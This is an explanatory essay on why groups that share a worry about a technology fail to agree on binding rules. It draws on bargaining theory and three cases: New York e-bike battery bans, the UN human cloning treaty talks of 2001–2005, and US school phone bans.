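# Why groups that share a concern about a technology still fail to agree on common rules

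## What has to be agreed before a shared worry becomes a common rule?

Human cloning, phones in classrooms, web tracking and, lately, artificial intelligence have all drawn critics from groups with very different values. A *shared concern* is a belief, held by groups that otherwise differ, that a technology causes or threatens harm. A *common rule* is a single text that binds all the groups and specifies what it covers, what it requires, who decides and what follows a breach. Economists and political scientists have studied the step from concern to rule for decades, mostly through trade talks, arms control and local budgets. A dispute over bicycles in New York involves the same elements on a smaller scale.

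In 2022 the New York City Housing Authority, the city's biggest landlord, proposed banning e-bikes from its 177,000 apartments because their lithium-ion batteries can catch fire. A tenant who stored one at home would have broken the lease, the local news site THE CITY (2022) reported. Tenants objected, as did supporters of the delivery riders who earn their living on these bikes, and the authority backed down. A year later it tried a milder rule that would allow each household one device with a battery certified as safe, according to THE CITY (2023).

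The danger was real. In October 2026 an e-bike battery started a fire in one of the authority's Bronx projects, and the bike blocked the apartment's exit, officials told City Limits (*11-Year-Old Boy's Death in Bronx NYCHA Fire is a 'Horrific Reminder'*, 2026). The fire killed four members of one family, and the city council held a hearing in November, according to The Riverdale Press' *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety* (2026). But people could oppose the ban without thinking the batteries were safe. A rider who sleeps next to a battery has as much reason to fear it as the landlord does, and can still want different lease terms.

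### What a rule has to settle

Groups can all oppose battery fires without committing to anything, but to write a common rule they have to agree on what it covers, how strict it is, who decides, who enforces it, who pays, and whether members may adopt stricter rules of their own.

Before a shared worry becomes a common rule, a group has to agree on what the rule covers and how strict it is. After a 2022 fire in a Manhattan tower, the boards of New York's co-ops and condominiums began to argue about bans of their own. Steven Sladkus, a lawyer who advises such boards, told the trade magazine Habitat that a ban on everything with a lithium-ion battery gets complicated where residents use battery-powered wheelchairs. Strictness also varies widely. Penn South's *Lithium-ion Battery Ban for Personal Mobility Devices* gives the text of a house rule that has kept e-bike and scooter batteries out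 of every apartment and common area of one co-op since September 2023. Aguilar (2026) reported in *Ontario looking to amend the Fire Code amid rise of fires* that Ontario's government proposed only to keep the vehicles out of the hallways of condos and apartment blocks.

Then someone needs the authority to choose. Amending a co-op's lease or a condo's bylaws typically takes a supermajority of the owners, which Sladkus called hard to obtain, while a board can change the house rules by its own majority vote. Many larger bodies use a *consensus procedure*, which requires the assent of all or nearly all participants. This lets a minority block a decision, and in the strictest form one refusal is enough. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025), which accredits the bodies that write national technical standards in the United States, uses a looser version that requires more than a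 simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity, and an effort to resolve every objection. One of its example voting tests is approval by two-thirds of those who vote, so if thirty people vote, eleven opponents can stop a standard.

Groups differ in their power to enforce a rule. A public landlord can use the lease, but a condo board has less power over owners. Sladkus told THE CITY (2022) that once owners had notice of a new rule, "one would hope and expect" them to comply. The property site Brick Underground (2022) noted that changing the house rules is relatively easy and enforcing them is harder. The rules also affect people differently. A ban takes away a delivery rider's income, while a certification rule requires the rider to buy a better battery. A neighbor who does not ride pays nothing under either rule, which helps explain who finds a ban reasonable.

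The last item is whether members may go further than the common rule. A *floor* is a minimum rule that leaves members free to be stricter. If Ontario's hallway rule worked as a floor, a co-op there could still ban e-bikes from its apartments. *Pre-emption* occurs when a higher authority's law displaces a lower one's, as when US federal law overrides state law. Co-op boards face this on a small scale. In *We're worried about lithium-ion battery fires in our building*, Arnold and Kwan advise that a building's e-bike policy will follow any city, state or national law that is passed. A group that already has strict rules can accept a floor, but it has good reason to oppose a law that would pre-empt them.

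### What happens if there is no rule

The *no-rule outcome* is the situation that results if talks fail, and each group compares every proposal with it. Bargaining theorists call it the reversion point. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) uses that term for the budget a town is left with when its voters reject a proposed one.

The comparison itself is clearest in a slightly earlier article. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, imagined officials who put a single spending plan to the voters, take it or leave it. Voter *i* says yes to a plan that spends *E* when

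V*ᵢ*(*E*) ≥ u*ᵢ*(q*ᵢ*),

where the left side is what the plan is worth to that voter and the right side is what the fall-back is worth. The spending level the voter would like best appears nowhere in the condition. Suppose a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the department can get past a majority, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis would pick the same size of new bridge either way.

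Oregon's school budget votes provided a test. Before 1987, a district that lost a budget vote fell back on an amount tied to its 1916 spending. In many districts that amount was zero, so a school board could in effect ask voters to choose between a large budget and no school. From 1987, a district that lost a vote kept at least the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited the boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

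These voters decided by majority. Where every group has to consent, the group that does best without a rule sets the limit on what can pass. Some invented scores for the housing dispute (higher is better) make the arithmetic plain:

| Outcome | Tenant who rides for a living | Neighbor who does not ride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 4 | 2 |
| Total ban | 1 | 9 |
| One certified device per household | 7 | 5 |
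| Certified devices, charged only outdoors | 5 | 7 |

The rider refuses the ban because 1 is less than 4. The neighbor would prefer a ban but will accept either of the milder rules, since 5 and 7 are both greater than 2. The two can still argue for a long time over which milder rule to choose.

The value people place on having no rule can also change. Two fires killed ten people in Brooklyn and the Bronx within about two weeks in the fall of 2026, and substandard e-bike batteries probably set off both. Komanoff (2026), in *GET OUT*, an essay for the street-safety site Streetsblog, argued that such fires should shock cycling's own champions into action. Deaths like these make having no rule (the first row of the table) worse for everyone, riders included, and so widen the range of rules that people will accept. But they don't make a ban any less harmful to someone who delivers food.

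### Five obstacles

Five things can keep groups that share a concern from agreeing on a common rule. Diplomacy illustrates them well because no higher authority can impose a rule on states. The examples below come from political scientist James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998).

1. No available rule is better than no rule for everyone. On one scholar's reading, most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceive of reaching with the Soviet Union.
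2. Several rules are better than none, but the groups rank them differently. This is a *distributional conflict*. World trade rounds regularly stalled over who would make the concessions, as when the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.
3. The groups accept the content but not who decides or enforces. Washington and Moscow bargained for six years over a complete ban on nuclear tests, and stuck mainly on how many inspections the Soviets would allow and how the inspectors would work.
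4. The groups doubt that others will comply. Without inspectors on Soviet soil, the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued, nobody could enforce a disarmament deal, and signing one would be dangerous.
5. Signing costs a group standing with its own members. Leaders who must hold together agencies and interest groups at home may find every new offer abroad expensive. Members may also read a ban on part of a practice as approval of the rest.

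The first two are hard to tell apart from outside, because the talks stall in both. Fearon doubted the reading of the 1950s given above for this reason. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. This suggests he expected a better deal later. A stalemate is therefore poor evidence that no acceptable rule exists.

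### Free riding, bargaining and enforcement

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case for doubting that other people will comply. His *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on a common interest unless someone compels them or offers each a separate reward for taking part, even when everyone agrees on the goal and the method. Many social scientists had assumed that a common interest was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of a person whose own cut in pollution makes no noticeable difference, and who may as well leave the effort to others. A rider who replaces a cheap battery is in a similar position, paying the whole price for safety that mostly benefits the people upstairs.

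Elinor Ostrom noted that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but Olson allowed for exceptions. He accepted that small groups may act voluntarily, though they will usually do less than would be best for them all, and he thought the theory not particularly useful for religious and philanthropic bodies. These exceptions matter when the parties are churches or a handful of large companies. Olson's logic explains why a shared concern needs an enforceable rule, but not which rule that should be.

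Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examines how states chose rules for dividing up radio frequencies and telecommunications. Krasner saw many workable agreements lying along the Pareto frontier, the set of deals from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Economists had tended instead to treat failed cooperation as a problem that better information or institutions could solve. In Krasner's account, states agreed on which outcomes to avoid but not on which one they wanted. When they cared little which one was chosen, as with radio spectrum before the 1970s, they settled the matter with little conflict. After new technologies shifted power among them, they fought over spectrum, and relative bargaining power mostly determined the result.

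Fearon put the two problems in sequence. Parties first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to keep each other to it, and their expectations about the second stage shape the first. In the model, two states choose between two deals, and the benefits of cooperation run from 0 to 1. The first state gets *x* under the deal it prefers and *y* under the other, and the second state gets the rest. A state that cheats gains *a* until the other notices, after a time Δ, and cooperation then ends for good. Each state bears a loss *c* for as long as there is no cooperation. The discount rate *r* is how quickly a state marks down future benefits, so a state with a low *r* cares about the long run.

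A deal that gives a state the share *z* is safe from cheating by that state when

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)].

If *r* falls by half, the deal can survive a detection lag twice as long. This is the familiar finding that people who expect to deal with each other for years can afford to cooperate. The bargaining stage is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way while delay costs both. If neither gives in at once, the expected wait for an agreement is

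(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Halving the discount rate *r* doubles the average delay. With Fearon's illustrative values (*x* = 1, *y* = 0, and a cost of 5 for each state), the average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10 percent and ten years at 1 percent. The longer a rule lasts, the more a party gains from getting the better version of it, and patient parties lose less by waiting. A longer future therefore makes bargaining harder, even though it makes enforcement easier. In a version of the model where neither state knows the other's costs, the side with less to lose from having no rule holds out longer and tends to win.

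Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, and he conceded that bargaining theory gives no single answer once parties can choose any compromise between the two. His evidence is a set of cases that fit the model, such as border disputes, which drag on because a settlement would last for generations, and central banks' quick agreements to prop up a currency for a few months. Discount rates are hard to measure, and Fearon did not attempt a systematic test.

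Another implication of the model is easier to trust because it rests only on common sense. Parties who expect everyone to cheat have no reason to bargain seriously, so they sign something vague, talk for show, or do not meet at all. Negotiations serious enough to leave a long record are therefore mostly ones where enforcement already looked possible, and in those cases disagreement over terms will seem to be the only obstacle. To correct for this, Fearon examined two decades of arms control instead of particular treaties. In the 1950s, when neither side could check on the other, the talks were largely propaganda, at least on the American side, though Fearon still judged the dispute over terms to be the larger obstacle. Serious bargaining came in the 1960s, first over a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could detect for itself, and later over missile limits that satellites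 could verify.

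## Why did a world opposed to cloning people fail to write a treaty against it?

Between 2001 and 2005 the member states of the United Nations (UN) tried to write a treaty against human cloning. Every delegation opposed cloning to produce a baby, and many called the matter urgent because two doctors had announced that the first cloned child could arrive within a year or two. The talks ended in March 2005 with only a non-binding declaration. Thirty-four states voted against it, including Britain, China and India, although all three wanted a ban on cloning babies.

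### One technique, two uses

To clone a person, a scientist would replace the nucleus of an unfertilized egg with the nucleus of a cell from that person's body. If this works, the egg starts to divide like any other embryo. In *reproductive cloning*, a doctor then implants the embryo in a womb. In *research cloning*, which its supporters usually called therapeutic cloning, the embryo grows in the laboratory to about 100 cells, and scientists then remove its stem cells, destroying it. Britain's delegate argued in October 2003 that such cells could turn into any of the body's 200 specialized cell types and might lead to treatments for incurable diseases, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2003).

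Professor Prentice, a scientist whom Costa Rica had brought to New York for the same debate, argues in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 10th meeting* (2005) that reproductive and research cloning produce the same embryo and differ only in what people do with it. For a government that dates human life from conception, research cloning is arguably worse, because the embryo is certain to die. Liechtenstein's delegate had already described the difficulty in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2002). People who treat the embryo's life as an absolute would rather see a cloned embryo born than killed, while people who think no clone should ever be born might prefer the reverse. Both groups opposed cloning babies, but their reasons led to conflicting views about what should happen to cloned embryos.

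### From a treaty to a declaration

France and Germany started the process in 2001 by proposing a treaty that would ban reproductive cloning and leave research cloning for later, because they did not expect a full ban to win general consent. *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, a history by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American nonprofit, notes that the treaty would have left each country free to restrict research cloning as it saw fit. This made it a floor in the sense used earlier. Germany itself had banned all human cloning in 1990.

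The two sides disagreed openly in October 2002 in the General Assembly's legal committee, where every member state has a seat. The French-German draft had about 50 co-sponsors. Spain, supported by the United States and Costa Rica, introduced a rival draft that called for a treaty against all human cloning and a moratorium on cloning embryos in the meantime. The committee postponed the decision for a year. Germany's delegate, Christian Much, later claimed that France and Germany had a clear majority in 2002 but chose not to force a vote, because a treaty meant for the whole world needed everyone's consent.

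By October 2003 Costa Rica led the campaign for a total ban, with 56 sponsors behind its draft. Belgium had taken over the campaign for a narrower treaty, with 14. The Belgian text required every party to ban reproductive cloning but let each choose whether to ban, suspend or strictly regulate research cloning. The total-ban side thought it had the votes. The American delegate pointed out that the committee had adopted 43 drafts by vote in her time there and argued that a few holdouts should not paralyze the rest. On November 6 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years. Belgium supported the motion, according to a United Nations press release on the meeting, and it passed by 80 votes to 79. A month later the full Assembly cut the delay to one year, and Britain's delegate said the country was "profoundly disappointed" (United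 Nations, *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda*).

The extra year changed little. In October 2004 Britain's ambassador said his country would neither negotiate nor sign a total ban. China offered to drop its objection to treaty provisions regulating research cloning, which it called an important concession, according to a United Nations (2004) summary of the debate. Neither side took up the other's text. In November Italy, which had backed the Costa Rican draft, proposed a non-binding declaration instead. The committee's chairman, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco, told The Washington Times (2004) that an open split over cloning would have been "unbearable" for the international community.

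Governments still split over one word, when Italy changed the phrase "human being", which negotiators had been working with, to "human life". Costa Rica's ambassador called the change "small but clever", according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005). The final text asks governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life, but nobody defined human life. Britain and the Netherlands voted no because they thought the clause could amount to a total ban. South Africa abstained. Its delegate reasoned that research cloning is consistent with the text because it aims to protect human life.

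| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov. 6, 2003 (committee) | Postpone the talks for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| Feb. 18, 2005 (committee) | Belgian amendment asking states to ban reproductive cloning outright | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| Feb. 18, 2005 (committee) | Approve the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| March 8, 2005 (full Assembly) | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

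The official result of the last vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, but the Center for Genetics and Society gives 87 in favor. The press release that the United Nations (2005) issued that day gives 84 and names every state, as does the chronology in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The UN lists 36 states as absent, and the Center counts 33. The extra three votes are probably those of Nigeria, Antigua and Barbuda, and Kyrgyzstan, whose delegates explained after the vote that they had been out of the room and supported the text. Seven delegations in all later told the UN secretariat that they had meant to vote yes, but the official result did not change.

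### Why not ban cloned babies first?

There were good reasons for a quick, narrow ban on cloning babies in 2002. Everyone already agreed on that much, and delaying it to seek a wider ban helped people such as doctors offering cloned babies for very large sums and the Raelians, a sect that claimed to have pregnancies under way. Researchers whose own countries forbade the work could move to one that had no law against it.

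Costa Rica's delegate, Carlos Díaz Paniagua, answered that private people may do whatever the law does not expressly prohibit, so a treaty against one form of cloning would implicitly permit the others. This is *implied permission*, the reading of a partial ban as approval of whatever it leaves out. Tanzania's delegate made the same argument in 2003, and the Holy See's observer warned that under a partial ban the UN would for the first time legitimize creating human beings in order to destroy them. In 2004 the American delegate said a partial ban would "essentially authorize" making embryos for destruction, according to the United Nations' *Ethical Issues Stressed as Legal Committee Continues Debate on Two Draft Texts* (2004).

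Liechtenstein's delegate replied that a state which allowed research cloning would do so because of its own politics, not because it had ratified a treaty about something else. This seems legally right. A laboratory in a country with no cloning statute could clone embryos with or without such a treaty, so the treaty would not have added to anyone's freedom. But Díaz Paniagua was also worried about the message the treaty would send, and many others saw the same message in it without any prompting from Costa Rica. Early in 2003 the German parliament told its government to change course at the UN. Members from the Greens, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats disliked seeing Germany promote a treaty that appeared to approve, at least indirectly, a practice that German law forbade. The anti-abortion group C-Fam was blunter, reporting the start of the talks in late 2001 under the headline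 *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*. A government that answered to such supporters would have suffered politically at home for signing.

Two further arguments did not depend on the message, and the first concerned enforcement. American delegates argued that once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos, nobody could control what happened to them, and the Philippines' delegate predicted that at least one would be implanted in a womb. If so, a narrow ban would not even prevent the birth of cloned babies.

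The other was about what would happen after a first treaty banned cloned babies. The French-German plan promised further talks on research cloning, but Díaz Paniagua noticed that the draft referred only to possibly regulating it. The American journal The New Atlantis, which favored a total ban, argued that a second treaty would never have had enough support and called the two-step plan a transparent ploy. Even if the plan was made in good faith, states that wanted to keep research cloning had a reason to bargain about it only because they also wanted a ban on cloned babies. Once they had that ban, having no rule on research would suit them, and the other bloc would have nothing left to offer.

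Norway opposed both kinds of cloning but at first accepted the two-step plan. In 2002 it backed the French-German draft, hoping that a ban on research cloning would quickly follow. By 2004 it was sponsoring the Costa Rican text. In 2005 it voted against the declaration, arguing that a statement without consensus was not worth having.

Britain was among the governments that refused a total ban. Its Parliament had debated embryo research for over 20 years and in 2001 had voted three to one to ban reproductive cloning and allow research cloning under license, with no work on embryos more than 14 days old. The British delegate thought it inconsistent to condemn research cloning while allowing in vitro fertilization, which also destroys embryos. States that wanted a total ban replied that adult stem cells would serve the same purpose without embryos. Britain also cited a joint statement in which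 63 science academies, including the American one, asked for a ban on reproductive cloning only.

The narrow side also doubted that a total ban would bind the countries where cloning research was being done. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and without Britain, China or Japan, a total ban would have covered mostly countries that did no cloning. Brazil's delegate added that countries could still pass stricter laws of their own under a narrow treaty. This did not satisfy total-ban states such as Italy, Chile and the Holy See, because they were concerned about embryos everywhere, not only in their own territory.

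### A worked illustration

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of what any government thought. Both blocs value a ban on reproductive cloning at +10 and no treaty at 0. Bloc A wants a total ban, and it assigns −12 to the permission for research cloning that a narrower ban would imply. Bloc B wants research to continue, and it assigns −15 to the research it would lose under a total ban.

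| Text | Bloc A | Bloc B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No treaty | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow ban | 10 − 12 = −2 | +10 |
| Total ban | at least +10 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Narrow ban plus a clause reserving judgment on research | 10 − 6 = +4 | +10 |

Each of the two plain texts leaves one bloc worse off than no treaty, so a body that needs both blocs adopts neither, even though both would gain from the one thing the texts have in common. Suppose the narrow ban also stated that nothing in it approves of cloning for research. If that halved A's loss to −6, A would come out at +4 and the treaty would pass. B would have every reason to accept the added sentence because it would lose little or nothing by it.

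The clause only works if A's remaining loss is smaller than its gain from the ban, and some delegates put that gain below 10. Italy's delegate said that a treaty against reproductive cloning would restate the obvious, since every state already opposed it. If enforcement worries or indifference cut the gain to 5, A ends at −1 and still refuses. A also has to compare the deal with holding out. If it sees an even chance of winning a total ban worth 10 later, waiting is worth 5, more than the 4 on offer. In 2003, with 56 sponsors, that hope was not unreasonable. But a total ban that did not cover B's laboratories would presumably have been worth less than 10, even to A.

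The revised French-German draft tried to address the fear of implied permission for research cloning. Greece's delegate thought it had succeeded, while Costa Rica called the relevant paragraph inadequate. The Belgian text may have made things worse. Belgium's delegate insisted that it did not endorse research cloning, but it listed regulated research as one of three acceptable choices, which a state already worried about implied permission could read as explicit permission. Greece's delegate supported the Belgian text and saw it as following UNESCO and the Council of Europe (whose 1998 protocol bans reproductive cloning), which had both left their wording on research cloning deliberately ambiguous.

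### The same quarrel in Congress

At the UN, the United States argued for a total ban on human cloning, though it had none at home. The House of Representatives passed a bill against all human cloning in 2001 and another in 2003. In the Senate, Sam Brownback and Mary Landrieu sponsored a matching bill, while a group that included Dianne Feinstein and Orrin Hatch sponsored a rival that would have outlawed implanting a cloned embryo but allowed research. The Senate passed neither. *The New Atlantis* compared the UN's deadlock to the fight in Congress and attributed the failure to the Bush administration's lack of votes in the Senate.

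Both bills would have made it a crime to clone a baby, yet the United States ended up with no federal law against it. The House decides by simple majority, and it passed the total ban. The Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to close a debate, so each camp had enough votes to block the other's bill. A senator who opposed research cloning could also object to the narrow bill on the same ground as Costa Rica, that banning only the cloning of babies would implicitly permit research cloning. The objection had more force in Congress, which writes criminal law directly, than in a treaty negotiation.

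### Did everyone want a treaty?

One explanation is that part of the total-ban bloc cared little about a treaty and used the talks to attack embryo research. Singapore's delegate complained in 2005 that others had "hijacked" the talks. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that the states that opposed postponement in 2003 wanted to send a message whether or not the negotiations succeeded. After both treaty drafts failed, a State Department spokesman called it a "moderate success" that the UN had taken no action endorsing cloning, and anti-abortion groups claimed a victory, according to the Catholic News Agency (2004).

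Most of this fits the implied-permission account equally well. A government that scores the narrow ban at −2 and no treaty at 0 will be relieved when the narrow ban fails, even if it sincerely wanted a total ban.

The amendment vote of February 2005 is better evidence. Belgium proposed that the declaration ask states to ban reproductive cloning unconditionally, and to ban other forms to the extent that they offend human dignity. Costa Rica, the United States, Italy and 52 other states voted against the amendment, although it would have plainly condemned reproductive cloning without endorsing research. They had some reason to, since it would have removed the words "human life", which they had fought for. Making only one of the bans unconditional could also suggest that the drafters were willing to tolerate some other forms of cloning. Honduras also argued that any amendment would wreck a fragile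 compromise. And because the declaration was not binding, the vote is a poor guide to what these states would have done with a treaty.

Costa Rica and its supporters did want a treaty, but chiefly one about embryos. Costa Rica submitted a complete draft convention in 2003, and that December its supporters tried to restart the drafting at once instead of waiting two years. Governments that only wanted a platform for their views had no need to do that.

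The effect of American lobbying is harder to assess. The Center for Genetics and Society reported that Washington pressed other delegations from early 2002, and noted that several small Pacific islands with close American ties voted with the United States in 2003. Singapore's delegate spoke of "the voice of power from capitals". Sierra Leone's delegate called it an affront to suggest that political pressure lay behind a position based on religion and ethics. The roll calls cannot show how much the lobbying mattered, because states that agreed with Washington and states that gave in to it would have voted the same way.

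The suspicion is probably right about the core of the bloc, which cared most about stopping embryo research and might not have been won over by any wording. It fits the outer members less well. Norway had accepted the narrow treaty in 2002. Mexico and Chile opposed all human cloning, but in February 2005 both voted to put a reference to reproductive cloning back into the declaration's preamble, an amendment that passed 59 to 47. If Much was right about the majority in 2002, France and Germany could have opened negotiations on a narrow treaty then, and Britain, China and Japan would likely have taken part. The United States would probably have stayed out, and it is unclear whether it would have joined later.

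## Why do parents and teachers who want less phone use disagree about school rules?

A government that disliked the cloning treaty could refuse to sign it, but an American state can restrict phones in its schools by majority vote, and most states have now done so. Parents, teachers and students still disagree about how strict the rules should be, who should enforce them, and whether a school may decide this for a family.

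### In class or all day

In the spring of 2026, the polling organization Pew surveyed 9,750 American adults about school phone bans (Gottfried, 2026, *More Americans now support than oppose all-day school cellphone bans*). Of these, 77 percent supported a ban on phone use in class for middle and high school students, but only 48 percent supported a *bell-to-bell* ban, which also covers lunch and the breaks between classes.

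Pew Research Center (2026) put the whole-day question only to people who backed a ban in class, and 63 percent of them said yes. Since 18 percent of all adults opposed even the class ban and 43 percent opposed the longer one, about a quarter of the public accepts the first and rejects the second. The drop is about as large among Republicans (81 to 55 percent) as among Democrats (74 to 44 percent). Pew's figures for different groups, in percent, are:

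| Group | Support ban in class | Support ban all day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults, 2024 | 68 | 36 |
| Parents of school-age children, 2024 | 65 | 36 |
| Adults, 2026 | 77 | 48 |
| Teenagers aged 13 to 17, fall 2025 | 41 | 17 |

The Washington Times (2024) reported the figures for parents, and *About 4 in 10 teens support cellphone bans in classrooms* (Park and Anderson, 2026) reported those for teenagers.

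How many students want a phone rule depends heavily on what a survey asks, since a student may dislike the idea of a ban and still prefer a modest rule to none. Around the time of Pew's survey of teenagers, a University of Southern California team asked nearly 400 teenagers which policy they preferred, and 76 percent chose some restriction, as did 93 percent of the adults surveyed (Saavedra, Rapaport and Silver 2026, in *Survey*). Support in a survey by Hopelab, a youth mental health organization, fell between those two surveys. It found that 64 percent of high school students favored a ban in class and a large majority opposed one for the whole day, according to the Center for Digital Thriving's *Behind the Bans* (2026).

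Parents and their own children disagree most clearly about locking phones away. For *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (2026), Allcott, Baron and colleagues worked with Gallup to survey about 1,800 pairs of parents and children on locking phones in pouches all day. On a scale from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support), parents averaged 0.37 and children −0.35.

Teachers tend to favor the stricter rule, an all-day limit. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, Figlio and Özek cite figures showing that 72 percent of public high school teachers call phones a major classroom problem and 83 percent of educators favor all-day limits with few exceptions. One likely reason is that under a class-only rule, each teacher has to get a roomful of teenagers to put their phones away at the start of every lesson.

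### What the disagreements are about

Many parents want to be able to reach a child in an emergency. In a 2024 National Parents Union survey cited by Figlio and Özek (2026) in the magazine Education Next, 56 percent said students should sometimes be allowed to use their phones at school. Mistry (2026) reports in *Better engagement or safety concern?* that some students around Pittsburgh expected to focus better under Pennsylvania's statewide all-day ban, which takes effect next year, while others feared being cut off in an emergency.

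Parents and teachers who want less phone use disagree mostly about strictness, meaning how quickly a student should be able to get to a phone. Schools can narrow the disagreement with locked pouches that open at magnetic stations around the building and with exceptions to the rules. Prinstein and Evans (2026), in *Cell Phone Policies in Schools*, urge lawmakers to allow exceptions for emergencies and for verified needs to contact family. An office landline would be enough for a forgotten lunch or a changed pickup time, but it would do much less for a parent who wants to hear directly from a child during a lockdown.

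Medical and learning needs cause less disagreement. Prinstein and Evans recommend exceptions for documented medical conditions and for students whose disability plans call for a device, and few people would object to either. But some students need phones for reasons that no plan covers. An 18-year-old described to the Center for Digital Thriving's interviewers using a phone app in place of an expensive calculator required for math class. After the ban, some classrooms had no calculators to lend. The school could buy more, so the dispute is over cost.

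People also disagree about who should do the work of enforcement, which falls mainly on teachers. Schools can shift some of that work by buying phone pouches, and some have spent tens of thousands of dollars on them. But a 16-year-old told the same interviewers that students constantly break the pouches open and repair them. The NEA's *Teachers and Principals Support Student Personal Device Use Policies* (2026), a summary by the largest American teachers' union, reports that principals had a much more favorable view than teachers of how well their schools carried out phone policies. That gap makes sense if principals choose the policy and teachers enforce it.

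Punishment does not fall equally on students. Figlio and Özek found that suspensions rose in the first year of a phone ban in a large Florida district, especially among Black students. At schools where students had used phones heavily, in-school suspensions of Black students rose by 30 percent, while the rates for white and Hispanic students held steady, according to Pineapple Report's *Florida Study*. Suspensions of Black students returned to their earlier level after about a year, The Hechinger Report reported. In Pew's survey of teenagers, 33 percent of Black students supported a ban in class, compared with 46 percent of white students. Pew did not ask why, but students who expect to be punished more have reason to like the rule less.

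The last dispute is about authority. In a 2024 Pew survey reported by TechSpot, 64 percent of people who opposed phone bans said that parents, not teachers or the state, should decide whether a child may use a phone in class. More opponents cited the difficulty of enforcement (73 percent) or the phone's value for teaching (70 percent), but a school can respond to those objections by changing the rule. Someone who thinks the school has no right to decide will object even to a mild rule unless it lets parents opt out, and a rule with an opt-out no longer binds every family.

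### What the evaluations found

The broadest American evidence comes from Allcott and colleagues, who studied schools that began using lockable pouches between 2023 and 2025. Students seal their phones in the pouches on arrival and carry them, locked, until dismissal. The researchers compared changes in these schools with changes over the same years in similar schools that did not buy pouches. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the pouches. Their similar trends before adoption support that assumption. The researchers also registered their analysis plan in advance.

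| Outcome | Change after schools adopted pouches |
| --- | --- |
| Share of students using phones in class for personal reasons (teachers' reports) | From 61 to 13 percent |
| Phone activity on campus (location data) | Down about 30 percent by the third year |
| Suspension rate | Up about 16 percent in the first year, then fading |
| Students' well-being | Down 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, up 0.16 by the second year after adoption |
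| Test scores, all schools | Close to zero, with any gain below about 0.008 standard deviations |
| Test scores, high schools | Up about 0.024 standard deviations, mainly in math |
| Attendance rate | Close to zero, with any gain below 0.056 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely students' results are spread. The high school gain would move a typical student up about 0.9 percentile points, while middle school scores fell by roughly half as much. The later gain in well-being is larger. For comparison, adults who left Facebook for four weeks in an earlier experiment that the researchers cite gained 0.09 standard deviations in well-being. However, the schools' well-being figures come only from those that chose to run a particular student survey, and nobody has yet followed these schools for more than three years.

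Most of the schools already had a looser rule, such as letting teachers decide or telling students to keep phones out of sight. The results therefore show the effect of moving from a loose rule to a strict one, rather than the effect of having any rule at all.

Figlio and Özek's Florida study is more favorable to bans. The district told students to silence their phones and keep them out of sight all day, and the researchers compared schools where phone use had been high with schools where it had been low. Test scores rose by about 0.6 percentile points in the second year, and unexcused absences fell. The study covers only one district and would miss any effect the ban had equally on both groups of schools.

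Studies abroad have also had mixed results. Allcott and colleagues list score gains after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, no gains in Sweden, and better grades for girls in Norway. In Chile, classroom restrictions modestly reduced phone use but did not measurably improve test scores.

Better evidence has narrowed a few of the factual disputes. There is now little evidence for the large academic gains that some people promised, and the disciplinary problems that others feared would last faded within a year or two. But each camp can find support in the pouch study. Yondr (2026), the company that sells the pouches, said the study confirmed that they improved well-being and classroom focus, although students reported little change in attention. *The best study to date on school phone bans* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cited the same results as a reason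 not to expect much educational benefit or treat bans as a moral crusade.

The evidence is weakest on the question that divides people most, whether to ban phones all day or only in class. Prinstein and Evans conclude that current studies offer little insight into which works better. They suggest choosing by purpose, since a class-only rule addresses learning and an all-day rule also addresses social and emotional harms outside lessons. This is sensible, but it requires people to agree on what the rule is for. Test scores can't show how much a small gain in math is worth to a parent compared with being able to text a child at noon.

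Public support for bans has grown anyway, by nine percentage points for bans during class and 12 for all-day bans between 2024 and 2026. Experience with bans may explain some of this, since students in Hopelab's survey were more likely to support them if their schools had them. But stricter schools may be in places where people already liked the idea.

### How the rules came about anyway

As recently as 2018, American schools mostly let each teacher set the rules on phones. By late 2025, 35 states and Washington, DC had laws or policies on phones in schools, and 22 of those dated from 2025, according to Prinstein and Evans. By spring 2026, at least 37 states and DC required districts to ban or restrict phones, according to WTOP, a Washington news station. Other counts from this year are slightly lower, partly because some include only laws. Almost two dozen states have passed laws banning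 phones from bell to bell.

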